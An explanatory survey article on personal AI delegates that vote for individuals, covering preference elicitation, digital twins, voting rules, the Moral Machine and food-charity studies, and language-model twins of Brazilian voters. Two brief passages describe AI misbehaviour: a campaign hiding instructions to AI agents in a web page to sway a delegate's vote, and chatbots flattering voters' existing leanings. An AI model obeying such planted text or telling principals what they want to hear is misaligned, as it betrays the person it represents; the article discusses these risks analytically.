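# Personal AI delegates in collective decision-making

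## What an AI delegate is and what it has to do

A personal AI delegate is a software agent that votes, negotiates or deliberates for one person, called its principal, in a group decision. An elected representative, by contrast, acts for thousands or millions of people. Proposals for AI delegates go back at least to 2018 (Low and Duys, 2026, *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*), but the language models that make such agents practical to build came later.

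A long ballot is the simplest setting for showing what a delegate would do. Colorado's ballot for November 3, 2026 has 14 statewide measures, on matters from income tax to hunting rights, according to CBS News' *Colorado voters face lengthy November ballot with 14 statewide measures*. The official voter guide is 128 pages long in English, as KOAA reported in *Last-minute voters in Colorado can use the Blue Book for nonpartisan information* (2026). Ballotpedia's *The Average 2026 Ballot Measure Is Written at a Graduate-School Reading Level* (2026) estimates that reading the average Colorado ballot title takes 33 years of education, using a formula that measures the length of words and sentences but not the difficulty of the ideas.

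Aspen Public Radio's *Nonpartisan presentations connect voters with information* (2026) describes how Kellee Morris, a yoga teacher from Snowmass, came to a public presentation on ballot measures unsure what some of them meant. She had lost family members to fentanyl and expected to vote yes on Proposition 132, which would make possession of any amount of the drug a felony. Then she heard that the measure would take discretion away from judges and might make people afraid to call for help during an overdose, and she decided she needed to do more research.

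Suppose Morris had used a delegate instead. It might have interviewed her for twenty minutes in the summer, read the 128 pages, and filled in all 14 choices. It might then have sent her the result with a short reason for each choice, and cast that ballot on the last day unless she changed something. This would have saved her an evening. The delegate would probably have voted yes on Proposition 132, because she would have said yes in the summer.

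### The four tasks

A delegate first has to elicit the principal's preferences, that is, find out what the principal thinks. It can do this through an interview, a questionnaire, a record of past votes, or traces such as reading habits. Morris's case shows why this is difficult. Her first answer was sincere, but she gave it up within the hour.

Next, the delegate has to predict what its principal would choose on a question the principal has never answered. A model that does this for a particular person is a digital twin, whether or not it has authority to act. When the twin has little information about its principal, it tends to express the language model's default view, called the model prior. Prediction also requires the agent to read material that other people wrote, which exposes it to prompt injection, in which someone places text in that material to change what the model does. For example,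 a campaign could hide an instruction to AI agents in the web page that argues its side.

A group decision then needs an aggregation rule, a procedure for turning individual preferences into a collective result. This rule is separate from the delegates, so a poor rule can produce a result that most principals dislike even if every delegate represents its principal perfectly.

Finally, the principal must be able to correct the record, because the delegate may have misunderstood or the principal may have changed their mind, as Morris did. Low and Duys, who built a public platform where agents deliberate for their users, call this correction "revision" and treat eliciting and predicting views as a single task, "representation". It is useful to keep eliciting and predicting separate because a delegate can succeed at one and fail at the other. For example, it may have a flawless record of an interview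 about taxes and still guess badly at the principal's views on fentanyl.

Fidelity is how closely a delegate's actions match what its principal would have done or wanted. For most questions these are the same, but for Morris they differed. Before the presentation she would have voted yes, and what she wanted once she knew more was less clear. A representative who set her wishes aside and acted on a judgement of her interests would be a trustee rather than a delegate. Proxy drift is a growing gap between delegate and principal, because the person changes, the model changes, or errors go uncorrected. Low and Duys argue that an agent whose user never revises it ends up reflecting the company that built its underlying model. If they are right, neglected delegates will err in the same direction, and their errors will not cancel out.

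### Advisers and delegates

The AI tools people use today are mostly advisers, which explain the options and leave the choice and the vote to the person. In a mid-October survey of 5,273 people, Pew Research Center's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026) found that only 8% of US adults were using chatbots for information about the 2026 elections. Two in five of those users, or about 3% of adults, were looking for suggestions on how to vote.

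The companies' chatbots stop short of telling people how to vote. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes the hours that Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia, spent discussing his ballot with ChatGPT. It told him that it should not tell him how to vote, but that it could compare the candidates by criteria he chose. In practice, comparing candidates is close to recommending one, since a comparison on a person's own criteria often has an obvious winner. A summary can also mislead without recommending anything. In Marketplace's *Voters weigh doing their election homework with AI* (2026), the reporter found that Claude described a California campaign finance measure as giving candidates more funding choices, when in the reporter's judgement it was about the influence of big money.

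A delegate that votes unless overruled prepares the whole ballot, shows it to the principal, and casts it unless the principal objects by a deadline. This treats silence as approval, but a principal who doesn't respond may have read the draft and agreed or may never have opened the message.

A delegate that acts alone votes without prior review. The principal can at most check the record later and correct the delegate for the next vote. Only this arrangement works when decisions are too fast or too numerous for anyone to review one by one, but whether the vote reflects the principal's wishes then depends entirely on how well the delegate has elicited their views and predicted their choice.

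Rafael Batista, a researcher interviewed by NPR, warned of a known weakness of AI advisers: a chatbot may select material that confirms the way a voter already leans, leaving the voter more confident without having learned more. He suggested that voters hide their preferences from the chatbot. The problem gets worse as the software gains authority. Hiding preferences works with an adviser, but a delegate needs them to do its job, so the tendency to please has to be removed from the model in some other way.

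### The shortage of attention

The main argument for delegates is that people do not have enough attention for the decisions that affect them. César Hidalgo, who directs the Center for Collective Learning, made this argument in his TED talk *A bold idea to replace politicians* (2018). He called direct democracy, in which citizens vote on bills themselves, naive because there is too much to decide. Over the two years of the 114th US Congress, the House considered more than 6,000 bills and more than 300 laws passed, which is nearly 60 bills and about three laws a week. The number of laws is the fairer measure, since most bills never get a floor vote, but three laws a week is still far more than most people would read.

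Hidalgo also rejected liquid democracy, a scheme in which voters hand their vote to someone they trust, who may pass it on. A few people at the end of the chain would decide for everyone and face the same large number of bills. He proposed automating representatives instead, so that a senate could have as many members as the country has citizens.

The second part of the argument is that parties bundle their positions on every issue into one programme, so a voter who agrees with half of it has to accept the other half too. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, describes this bundling as a way to save voters effort, without any guarantee that the bundles suit them. A software agent could save them that effort while considering each proposal separately.

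The evidence that people have little attention to spare comes mostly from low turnout. *Augmented Democracy*, a set of questions and answers that Hidalgo wrote to accompany the talk, cites Madrid, where residents could direct some 30 million euros of public money in one round, but only a few proposals ever drew more than a few dozen votes. Umberto Grandi's *Agent-Mediated Social Choice* (2018) cites another Madrid vote, on renovating an important square, in which 8% of eligible voters took part.

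Grandi, a computer scientist in Toulouse, mentions a somewhat different explanation for why people stay away, which political scientists call the paradox of voting. Voting takes more effort than the expected benefit justifies, because a single vote almost never changes the result. An agent that reads for people removes the obstacle if they stay away because the reading takes too long. But if they stay away because one vote hardly counts, the delegate's vote hardly counts either, and the principal has as little reason to check the delegate as to vote in person. Low and Duys report that people on their own platform do not bother to check what their agent said when a deliberation will change nothing. A delegate therefore reduces the attention that voting requires but still needs some for corrections, and getting that attention may be the harder part.

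### Augmented democracy and voting avatars

Hidalgo calls his proposal augmented democracy. A user creates a digital twin and gives it active data (surveys, questionnaires and corrections of wrong predictions) and passive data (reading habits, purchases and social media behaviour). The user then picks a prediction algorithm from an open marketplace and can switch at any time. The algorithm combines the user's data with information about a bill to predict the user's vote. In the talk, Hidalgo described a range of settings, from an "autopilot" to a twin that asks before every decision.

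He wanted each user to control the store that holds their data, and the system to work like email, with many providers and no owner. The system would keep individual predictions private but publish the total support for a bill, the geographic spread of that support, and the accuracy and bias of the competing algorithms.

Hidalgo offers a limiting case that makes the idea less strange. If every twin simply copied the votes of the member of Congress for its user's district, the outcome would be exactly the present system. Personal twins are then a dial that a society can turn as far as it likes. He did not propose turning it far. The trials were to be unofficial and non-binding, in places such as libraries and universities, and he wrote that the technology was not yet ready for competent twins. He also wrote that the idea was never to hand democracy over to a senate of digital twins, which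 sits awkwardly with the senate of software in his talk. (Gudiño-Rosero, Grandi and Hidalgo later tested language models as twins, on data from Brazilian voters.)

Grandi's version gives the delegate more authority. He imagines a citizen, Sylvia, whose "voting avatar" is authorised by a central voting authority to cast real votes. Each morning she receives the day's political agenda, and on most days she ignores it. The avatar has already searched for opinions, consulted influential avatars and prepared a vote on each item. It has learned from the votes Sylvia casts herself every month, from her emails and social media, and from conversations after it made a wrong or debatable decision. When she looks at the agenda, she finds a summary of reasons, links to authors she trusts, a list of her past decisions, and a warning if the proposed vote conflicts with her earlier positions.

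One episode in the story of Sylvia shows why passive data is risky. Her avatar suggests a vote against extra visas for refugees from colonies on Mars because it treated dubious sources she had read out of curiosity as evidence of her beliefs. She corrects it in a five-minute conversation, which she finds also helps her form a solid view. The correction therefore partly creates the preference that the avatar then records. Fidelity is hard to measure in such a case because she had no finished opinion for the avatar to match.

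Grandi listed the open problems, including how to represent a voter's views, how to prevent vote buying when so much data about votes exists, how an avatar should explain its behaviour, and what legal status its decisions would have. As a first step, he suggested a system much closer to an adviser, building on the questionnaires that already match voters with parties in Britain and the Netherlands.

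### Combining the choices of many people

Both proposals need an aggregation rule, and the choice of rule can decide the outcome even when every preference is known exactly. Colorado's ballot offers an example with three options. CBS News reports that Proposition 136 would permanently cap the state's flat income tax at its current 4.4%, while Amendment 87 would replace the flat tax with graduated rates. Voters can also reject both and keep the current law. Suppose 100 voters rank the three options as follows (the numbers are invented).

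| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | Cap | Current law | Graduated tax |
| 30 | Current law | Graduated tax | Cap |
| 19 | Graduated tax | Current law | Cap |

Pairwise majority compares the options two at a time. The cap wins because it beats both current law and the graduated tax by 51 to 49. This method does not always produce a winner. Suppose one voter prefers the cap, then current law, then the graduated tax. A second prefers current law, then the graduated tax, then the cap, and a third prefers the graduated tax, then the cap, then current law. The cap would then beat current law, current law would beat the graduated tax, and the graduated tax would beat the cap, each by two to one, so no option would beat both of the others.

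The Borda count gives points by rank, in this case two for first place, one for second and none for third. Among the 100 voters, the cap gets 102 points, current law 130 and the graduated tax 68. Current law wins because nobody ranks it last. The Borda count favors broadly acceptable options, while pairwise majority lets the 51 people who rank the cap first prevail over the 49 who rank it last. More accurate delegates won't settle which rule is fairer, because that is a question of values.

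Gudiño-Rosero uses the win rate, which is similar to the Borda count but still works when people have compared only some of the pairs. An option's win rate is the number of times people chose it divided by the number of times it appeared in a pair. With complete rankings, the two methods put the options in the same order. Current law, for instance, wins 130 of its 200 comparisons, a win rate of 65%.

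In approval voting, each person marks every option they find acceptable, and the option with the most marks wins. If all 100 voters approve their top two, current law wins with 100 marks, against 51 for the cap and 49 for the graduated tax. If they all approve only their favourite, the cap wins with 51. The rankings are the same in both cases, so a delegate that knows a principal's ranking still has to learn which options the principal finds acceptable. Colorado's procedure is somewhat similar, since a voter may vote yes on both tax measures and, if both pass, the one with more yes votes governs where they conflict.

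Voters can also gain by misreporting their preferences. In the earlier Borda count, where current law was winning, supporters of the cap can make it win by falsely putting current law last, but only if the right number of them do so. If 30 of the 51 do, current law falls to 100 points, the graduated tax rises to 98, and the cap wins with 102. If all 51 do, the graduated tax wins with 119 points, and the cap's supporters get the option they like least.

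The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem covers voting rules that pick one winner from rankings and under which at least three options can win. Every such rule gives some voter a reason to misreport their preferences in some situation, unless one fixed voter always decides the outcome. Grandi objects that such results assume perfectly rational voters, which limits how well they apply to human elections. Software agents come closer to meeting that assumption. Thirty strangers in Colorado could hardly arrange for the right number of them to misreport, but delegates that share data or run on the same model perhaps could.

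Grandi's story includes a "strategic voting" button, which Sylvia leaves off. If she switched it on, the avatar might submit a ranking that differs from her true preferences to get a result she wants. To correct the avatar, she would then have to check both its model of her preferences and its forecast of how everyone else will vote.

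## Voting with learned preference models: driverless cars and a food charity

While Grandi was imagining voting avatars, computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon University and the MIT Media Lab were building a much simpler kind of delegate. It was a short list of numbers recording how much one person cared about each feature of a choice.

Researchers call the approach virtual democracy. It starts with pairwise comparisons, in which a person sees two options and picks one. A program uses these answers to learn a model of the person's preferences, which also covers options the person has never seen. When a real decision comes up, the program predicts how each person would rank the options and applies a voting rule to the predicted rankings. The ideal in *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy* (Kahng, Lee and colleagues, 2019) is the result the voters would have reached if someone had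 asked them all.

### Driverless cars

The Moral Machine is a website that asks visitors what a driverless car should do when its brakes fail and someone will die whatever it does. In one scenario, the car can either hit pedestrians crossing on a green light, including a doctor and a cat, or kill its passengers, including a girl and two elderly people. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) describes a system that learns to choose between such outcomes from 18,254,285 comparisons made by 1,303,778 visitors, or about 14 each.

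The system describes every outcome with 23 numbers. Twenty of them count the characters of each type (pregnant women, male athletes, dogs and so on), and the other three give the total number of characters, whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, and whether they are crossing legally. For each visitor, the system estimates a weight for each number. It scores an outcome by multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results. The visitor is more likely to choose the outcome with the higher score.

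The probability that a visitor with weights β chooses outcome x over outcome z is Φ(β·(x − z)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose, with invented weights, that a visitor gives each human survivor 1 and each surviving dog 0.3. Saving two people then scores 2, and saving one person and two dogs scores 1.6. The difference is 0.4, so the model predicts that the visitor will save the two people 66% of the time. The learning step picks the weights that make the visitor's actual answers most probable.

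A car in an emergency has no time to evaluate 1.3 million models, so Noothigattu and colleagues averaged the models' weights into a single list in advance. The car would use this list only if it had no technical way to avoid the accident and no legal rule settled what to do. It would then choose the outcome with the highest score under the averaged weights.

Averaging also removes the problem of choosing a voting rule. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that once the system has a single averaged model, the Borda count, pairwise majority and most other common rules all accept the same winner. The rules disagreed in the Colorado tax example because the voters fell into blocs. The averaged model has no such blocs, because it describes a society whose members all share one set of weights and differ only by random noise.

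The system's reported accuracy measures how often the averaged model chose the same outcome as a Borda count over the individual models. In 3,000 test dilemmas, the two agreed in 98.2% of cases with two options and 95.1% with ten. This shows that averaging loses little information from the individual models, but not that those models match the people they represent. Noothigattu and colleagues say they could not check this, because nobody knows what the 1.3 million visitors would jointly choose.

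In their simulations with 20 voters and 10 features, learning from 30 comparisons per voter gave the right group decision 84.3% of the time, and learning from 100 gave it 92.4% of the time. With 20 features and 30 comparisons, the figure was only 74.6%. The Moral Machine had 23 features and about 14 comparisons per visitor, so the individual models are probably poor, though many of their errors may cancel out across so many people. Noothigattu and colleagues also point to later work that improved the predictions by assuming that everyone's weights come from a common distribution. Under that assumption, a person who has answered few comparisons gets a model close to the average person's, much as a language model falls back on its model prior.

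*Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) raises a different problem: the website's answers were collected for another purpose. Edmond Awad, one of the researchers behind the site, has said that it was originally meant only to describe what people prefer, yet he also helped write the proposal to let the same answers decide what cars do. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge the change of purpose. A visitor who clicked through 13 dilemmas out of curiosity had not appointed a delegate, and might have answered more carefully if they had known a car would act on the answers.

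### The food charity

Several of the same researchers then tried virtual democracy with people who knew what their models were for. 412 Food Rescue is a Pittsburgh nonprofit whose volunteer drivers take surplus food from shops and other donors to organisations such as food pantries and shelters. On a busy day, one dispatcher had to find recipients for more than 100 donations. Dispatchers often chose whichever recipient was convenient, and 20% of the recipient organisations received 70% of the donations.

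The charity wanted an algorithm to suggest recipients, but any algorithm would have to weigh recipients' need against their distance from donors. Donors tend to be in wealthier areas, so sending food to the nearest recipient saves drivers time but leaves poorer neighbourhoods with less. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) asked the people involved to settle this trade-off by training models to vote for them.

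The study lasted a year and began with 23 participants (counting a couple who took part together as one): three of the charity's staff, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers and six donors. Fifteen completed all the individual sessions, including all three staff but only two of the donors. Almost all the participants were white, which Lee and colleagues attribute to recruiting volunteers from the charity's contact list.

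The participants helped to decide which features the algorithm should consider. They then compared pairs of possible recipients for a donation, with seven facts about each, such as its distance from the donor and the date of its last delivery. Each voter made roughly 100 comparisons, according to Kahng and colleagues. Participants could also write their own rule by giving each feature a score. Writing a rule made them put into words a policy they had been following implicitly, and a new round of comparisons let them check whether they agreed with it. At the end, each participant saw the model learned from their comparisons and the one based on their rule, along with some decisions each would make, and chose the one that fitted their views best.

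When a donation arrives, each model ranks the hundreds of possible recipients. The Borda count combines these rankings, weighting the four groups in proportions that the participants chose. The dispatcher then sees the top recommendations, with the average rank that each group's models gave them and any feature that makes a recipient stand out. The principals do not review their delegates' votes, but a human still sees the result before the food is sent.

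The learned models predicted about 90% of the voters' pairwise choices correctly, where guessing would get 50%. Participants felt confident that their models represented their beliefs, and they trusted the combined algorithm and considered it fair. When tested on records of past donations, the algorithm distributed food more equitably than the dispatchers had, without sending it farther. Building the models also exposed inconsistencies in how the charity's managers made decisions.

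These results are encouraging, but they come from a small group of volunteers who spent hours on the task. Participants' confidence in their models is also weaker evidence of fidelity than the 90% figure, since people may come to like a model they have worked on. Lee and colleagues found signs that how a model is built may influence the beliefs participants express. Like Sylvia's five-minute talk with her avatar, the sessions partly formed the views that the models then recorded.

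The people who eat the food had no models of their own. Lee and colleagues explain that these clients usually don't know how the food reached them, and that the charity had no contact details for them. Staff of the recipient organisations represented the clients' interests instead, acting as trustees. The algorithm was built from faithful delegates, but it still relied on the staff's judgement of what the clients needed.

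### Which voting rule withstands wrong predictions

A list of 300 recipients contains 44,850 pairs, so a model that gets nine in ten comparisons right would still put nearly 4,500 pairs in the wrong order. Kahng and colleagues therefore asked which voting rules would give the same result from the predicted rankings as from the voters' true ones.

They assume that each voter has a true ranking and that the predicted ranking varies around it according to the Mallows model, a standard model of noisy rankings. The probability of a prediction is proportional to φ^d, where d is the number of pairs of options it puts in the wrong order and φ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the amount of noise. When φ is near 0, the prediction is almost always perfect, and when φ is 1, every ranking is equally likely. Two options next to each other in the true ranking are predicted in the right order with probability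 1/(1 + φ), and options further apart are more likely to be ordered correctly.

Suppose a donation could go to a shelter, a food pantry or an after-school programme, and there are 100 voters. Of these, 52 rank the shelter first, the pantry second and the programme third. The other 48 rank the pantry first, the programme second and the shelter third. Set φ to 1/9, so that the models order neighbouring options correctly 90% of the time. They then get a voter's first and last choices in the right order about 98% of the time. (The voters are invented, but the two blocs follow the pattern that Kahng and colleagues use in their proof.)

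| | True preferences | Predicted, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer shelter to pantry | 52 | 47.8 |
| Prefer pantry to shelter | 48 | 52.2 |
| Borda points, pantry | 148 | 142.2 |
| Borda points, shelter | 104 | 103.5 |
| Borda points, programme | 48 | 54.3 |

Under pairwise majority, the shelter should win, but on the predicted preferences it usually loses to the pantry. The 52 voters who prefer the shelter rank the pantry just below it, so the models mispredict about five of them. The 48 who prefer the pantry rank the shelter last, so the models mispredict about one of them. With 100 voters, chance sometimes preserves the correct order, but with 10,000 in the same proportions it almost never would.

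The Borda count uses each voter's full ranking of the three options. When a model mistakenly swaps two adjacent options in a voter's ranking, each option's score changes by one point, while swapping the first and last changes each score by two. Pairwise majority counts either mistake as one whole vote. Prediction errors mostly involve adjacent options, and the Borda count gives those errors less weight.

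Kahng and colleagues prove that both halves of the example hold more generally. If the gap between two options' true Borda scores is large enough, the chance that prediction errors reverse their order shrinks exponentially as the number of voters grows. The required gap depends on the models' accuracy. They also show that every rule that follows pairwise majorities whenever these contain no cycle will almost certainly produce the wrong ranking for some sets of preferences, even though every majority is a fixed share of the electorate. Many well-known voting methods are rules of this kind.

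The second result shows what can happen with pairwise majority, which often does better. If 55 voters instead of 52 had put the shelter first, it would have kept a narrow lead on average. The Borda count can also go wrong when scores are close. In simulations with 100 voters and 40 options, Kahng and colleagues found no reversals for φ up to 0.3. With more noise, closely matched options changed places, but the error rate fell quickly as the gap between their scores widened.

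Robustness here means only that a rule picks the same winner from predicted preferences as it would from people's actual ones. With perfect predictions, pairwise majority would still have sent the food to the shelter and the Borda count to the pantry. A rule that ignored the voters and always chose the pantry would be perfectly robust. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) applies a more demanding test. It proves an upper limit on how far the total welfare from the Borda winner can fall short of the best available option when people's votes are partly random.

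How much noise the 90% figure implies also depends on how far apart the compared options were in the voter's ranking. If they were neighbours, the noise is as low as in the example. But if they were the voter's first and thirtieth choices, φ would be about 0.9 by the formula that Kahng and colleagues derive, and the models would order neighbouring options correctly only about 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Kahng and colleagues therefore prove their result for any assumed distance between the compared options, requiring a larger gap in scores as the distance grows.

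Their proof also assumes that the errors in different voters' models are independent. Delegates that all run on one language model may err in the same direction, so they fit this assumption less well than models trained separately on each person's answers.

### The tyranny-of-the-majority objection

A minority can lose out even without random error. In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) assume that every individual model is perfect and examine the averaging step of the driverless-car system. They imagine a population of two groups, where the members of each group all agree with one another, and ask how often the averaged weights lead to the smaller group's preferred choice when the two groups disagree.

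We can picture each group's weights as an arrow of the same length. The angle between the arrows shows how much the groups disagree. At 90 degrees they disagree on half of all pairs of options, and at 180 degrees on every pair. The average is a third arrow between them, and the share of disputes that the minority wins equals the angle between the majority's arrow and the average, divided by the whole angle between the two groups' arrows.

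When a 30% minority's arrow is 90 degrees from the majority's, it turns the average about 23 degrees, and the minority wins 26% of the disputes. At 150 degrees, the average turns only about 19 degrees, and the minority wins 13%. When the arrows point in nearly opposite directions, the minority's arrow mostly shortens the average without turning it, and only the direction affects the decision. A minority therefore wins the smallest share of disputes when it disagrees with the majority most.

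Strategic reports make matters worse, because whatever weights the minority reports, the majority can exaggerate its own in the other direction until the average is exactly what it wants. If both groups settle on reports that neither would gain by changing, the majority wins every dispute. When the groups are nearly equal in size and want almost opposite things, no such stable pair of reports exists, and each group would keep changing its report in response to the other. Feffer and colleagues argue informally that members can do this without conspiring, as long as they know the groups' sizes and which way the average points.

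It is debatable how far this applies to the Moral Machine. Its visitors answered random comparisons and could not submit weights directly. Few could have worked out where the average of 1.3 million people lay, though delegates with access to each other's data might be able to. Real groups are also less uniform, but Feffer and colleagues maintain that the problem persists when members differ.

An ordinary majority vote on each dispute would give the minority nothing, so averaging honest reports still gives it more. Keeping everyone's model separate, as the food charity does, doesn't solve the problem by itself, because with two options the Borda count is the same as a majority vote. Feffer and colleagues consider taking the median of each weight instead of the average. In their two-group setting, this removes the reward for exaggerating, but the majority then wins every dispute even when everyone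 is honest.

They also discuss choosing one person at random and following that person's preferences. Nobody gains by lying, and a 30% minority wins 30% of disputes on average. Economists have long found this unattractive because it leaves too much to chance and ignores everyone else. That seems a stronger objection for a single important decision than for a charity with 100 donations a day, where the luck would soon even out.

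In *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*, Chandak, Goel and Peters (2024) present voting rules that share out a series of decisions without a lottery. Under these rules, a group of 30% of voters that agrees every time gets its way on about 30% of the decisions (generative social choice gives similar guarantees for sets of statements). One of the rules requires no information about future decisions. In a test, they trained a preference model for each country on Moral Machine data and had the models vote. The benefits were spread more equally than under one global model, except when the countries already had very similar preferences.

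Proportional rules suit the food charity well, because a pantry that misses one donation can receive a later one. They suit driverless cars less well. Two identical emergencies could end differently because the minority was due a decision, and the person who died in the second would not benefit from the decisions being fair overall.

A further objection is that even a perfectly proportional system would give prejudiced voters influence in proportion to their numbers. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) contrasts moral questions with a famous contest to guess the weight of an ox, in which the average guess came very close to a true weight that anyone could check. Averaging moral judgements often just repeats the majority's view or the status quo. The paper's example is prejudice against Roma people, which most of the population shares in some parts of Europe.

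Feffer and colleagues conclude that better voting rules alone cannot reconcile conflicting values and that people also need ways to debate those values. Noothigattu and colleagues suggest adding ethical or legal principles to the system over time and using the vote only where the principles don't settle a decision. Such principles could rule out decisions based on gender or profession, both of which are in the Moral Machine data, but someone would still have to choose the principles.

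## Digital twins of Brazilian voters

The food charity's models could rank any recipient because the same seven facts described each one. Policy proposals have no such shared list of features, but a language model can read their text directly. *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo, 2024) tested whether a language model can therefore serve as a voter's digital twin.

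The data came from Brazucracia, a website where volunteers could help put together a government programme during Brazil's 2022 presidential election. Volunteers saw two proposals at a time and chose the one they preferred. There were 67 proposals, most from the programmes of the two main candidates, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva on the left and Jair Bolsonaro on the right, and seven from a third candidate, Ciro Gomes. The 267 participants made 8,719 choices, or about 33 each. They also gave their age, sex, education, political orientation and where they lived.

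### Predicting strangers

Gudiño and colleagues split the participants at random into two halves. They turned each choice by the first half into a short text that described the voter (a young, left-wing, college-educated man in urban Rio de Janeiro, for example), listed the two proposals and gave the voter's answer. They then fine-tuned six language models, training them further on these texts while adjusting only about 12% of the parameters. They gave each model similar descriptions of the people in the second half and had it predict their choices.

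The models had seen none of the choices of the people they were predicting, only a demographic description of each person. Two young left-wing graduates from Rio would get the same prediction for every pair of proposals, even if they disagreed. The proposals were the same 67 as in training. A delegate usually has the opposite task, since it has information about its principal's views and faces new proposals. In *One Person, One Bot*, a proposal to give every citizen a voting agent, Lavi (2025) sees the Brazilian study as a shift from actually representing people to simulating them with generalized twins. Gudiño and colleagues call their own representation of each person minimalistic.

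The best of the six models, LLaMA-2, predicted 76.68% of the choices correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-3.5 Turbo, Mistral and Falcon each got about 70%. BERT, an older and smaller language model included for comparison, did no better than guessing.

They also compared the models with a "bundle rule", which assumes that people always prefer the proposals of the candidate on their own side. They compared each model with the rule in four cases, one for each combination of participant group (left-wing or conservative) and programme (Lula's or Bolsonaro's). The models were more accurate than the rule in 21 of the 24 cases. For left-wing participants' choices involving Lula's proposals, the rule was right 71% of the time and every model at least 80%. The models also correctly predicted between 65% and 77% of choices between two proposals from the same programme, for which the rule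 makes no prediction.

The bundle rule is a fairly weak baseline, though. A stronger one would always pick the proposal that the first half of the participants liked better, whoever the voter was. If nearly everyone prefers cheaper medicines to green bonds, a model can predict that choice without any information about the voter. This may explain some of the models' success with proposals from the same programme.

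The answers also depended on which proposal came first. Gudiño and colleagues presented each pair in both orders and counted how often a model's choice stayed the same. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Falcon were generally consistent in more than 70% of cases, but the other models, including LLaMA-2, were not. A delegate with this sensitivity would cast some of its votes based on the order in which the proposals were listed.

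### Estimating a group from 13 people

The twins were more useful for estimating what the whole group wanted. Gudiño and colleagues measured each proposal's support by its win rate, the share of its comparisons that it won. They took a random 5% of the 267 participants, about 13 people, and compared the win rates in that sample with those in the full group. They measured the match with R², the square of the correlation between the two sets of win rates, which is 100% when the correlation is perfect.

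With the 13 people alone, R² was about 30%. This is unsurprising, because 13 people make only some 430 choices in total, so each of the 67 proposals appears about 13 times and its win rate is mostly luck. The researchers then fine-tuned a model on those people's choices, used it to predict the choices of about 50 others from their demographics, and added the predictions to the sample. R² rose to about 75%. When they started with a quarter of the participants, the gain was only 7 to 10 points.

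An R² of 75% means that the predictions put the proposals in roughly the right order, but not that they got the level of support right. If the predictions had pulled every win rate halfway towards 50%, R² would not have changed. That error would be harmless in a Borda count, where only the order matters, but not in a referendum that needs 60% to pass. The results also cover only these 267 volunteers, who leaned left, and Gudiño and colleagues make no claim about Brazilians in general.

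In a further test, closer to what a delegate does, the model predicted additional choices by people whose earlier choices it had been given. The estimate of the group's preferences improved even more. The researchers suspect this is because a sample of someone's own choices is more informative than demographics alone.

### Twins built from interviews and surveys

The six models are old and mostly small by the standards of 2026. Gudiño-Rosero includes the same results in his thesis. In later chapters, he builds twins of Swiss parties and studies attacks on AI-mediated deliberation. Other researchers have meanwhile built twins from far more information about each person.

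In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) used an AI to interview 1,052 US adults for about two hours each. It asked about their life stories and views on society, and followed up on their answers. The participants then took the General Social Survey (a long-running survey of American attitudes) and a personality test, and played economic games for real money. The study first appeared as *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*. A 2026 revision repeats the simulations with a recent model, Claude Opus 5.5. The model reads a person's interview, survey answers or both, then answers new questions as that person.

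With demographics alone, the twins matched their human counterparts' answers on 60.4% of the survey questions. Giving everyone the most common answer would have scored 59.3%. The interview raised the figure to 69.4%, and the interview and survey together raised it to 72.8%. When the participants took the survey again two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers 79.5% of the time.

In one of the comparisons, which closely resembles the Brazilian design, Park and colleagues fine-tuned a model on some participants' answers and had it predict other people's answers to the same questions from demographics. It got 62.2% right, compared with 75.2% when they repeated this with interviews and surveys. The 62.2% is three points more than always guessing the most common answer would get, so the Brazilian models may also have learned mainly which proposals were popular. But a voter's politics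 probably reveal more about a choice between Lula's and Bolsonaro's proposals than about the average survey question.

A delegate might not need the full two-hour interview. When Park and colleagues deleted a random 80% of each interview, leaving the equivalent of 24 minutes, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. The summer interview imagined earlier for Kellee Morris, the Colorado voter, would also last about 24 minutes.

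*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) used questionnaires instead. The researchers asked 2,058 Americans 500 questions over several weeks, mostly about personality, reasoning and money, and published the data so that anyone could build twins from it. Their own twins scored 71.7% on held-back questions, most of which came from well-known experiments in behavioural economics.

Classic experiments are an easy test if the language model's training data describes them. For *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) therefore invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, on subjects from politics to luxury goods, and asked their twins the same questions. The twins scored 74.8%, and twins given only demographic information scored 74.6%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

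| Source of the answers | Park and colleagues | Toubia and colleagues | Peng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 35% | 59.2% | 62.9% |
| Most common answer | 59.3% | – | – |
| Language model without personal information | – | – | 73.4% |
| Twin with demographics only | 60.4% | – | 74.6% |
| Twin with full information | 72.8% | 71.7% | 74.8% |
| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% | 81.7% | – |

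Only figures in the same column are comparable, because the studies score answers differently. Park and colleagues count exact matches, while the other two studies give partial credit for near misses. For example, a twin that answers 6 on a seven-point scale when the person answered 5 scores 83%. This partial credit is why random answers score so high in those two studies.

### What the percentages measure

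The best-known figure for digital twins is 85%, from the first version of Park and colleagues' study. This is the twins' accuracy divided by the accuracy with which people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) stresses that it is not the share of answers the twins got right. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports a corresponding figure of 74% for demographics alone. In the revised study, simply choosing the most common answer to each question would score about 75% if we divide the averages in the same way.

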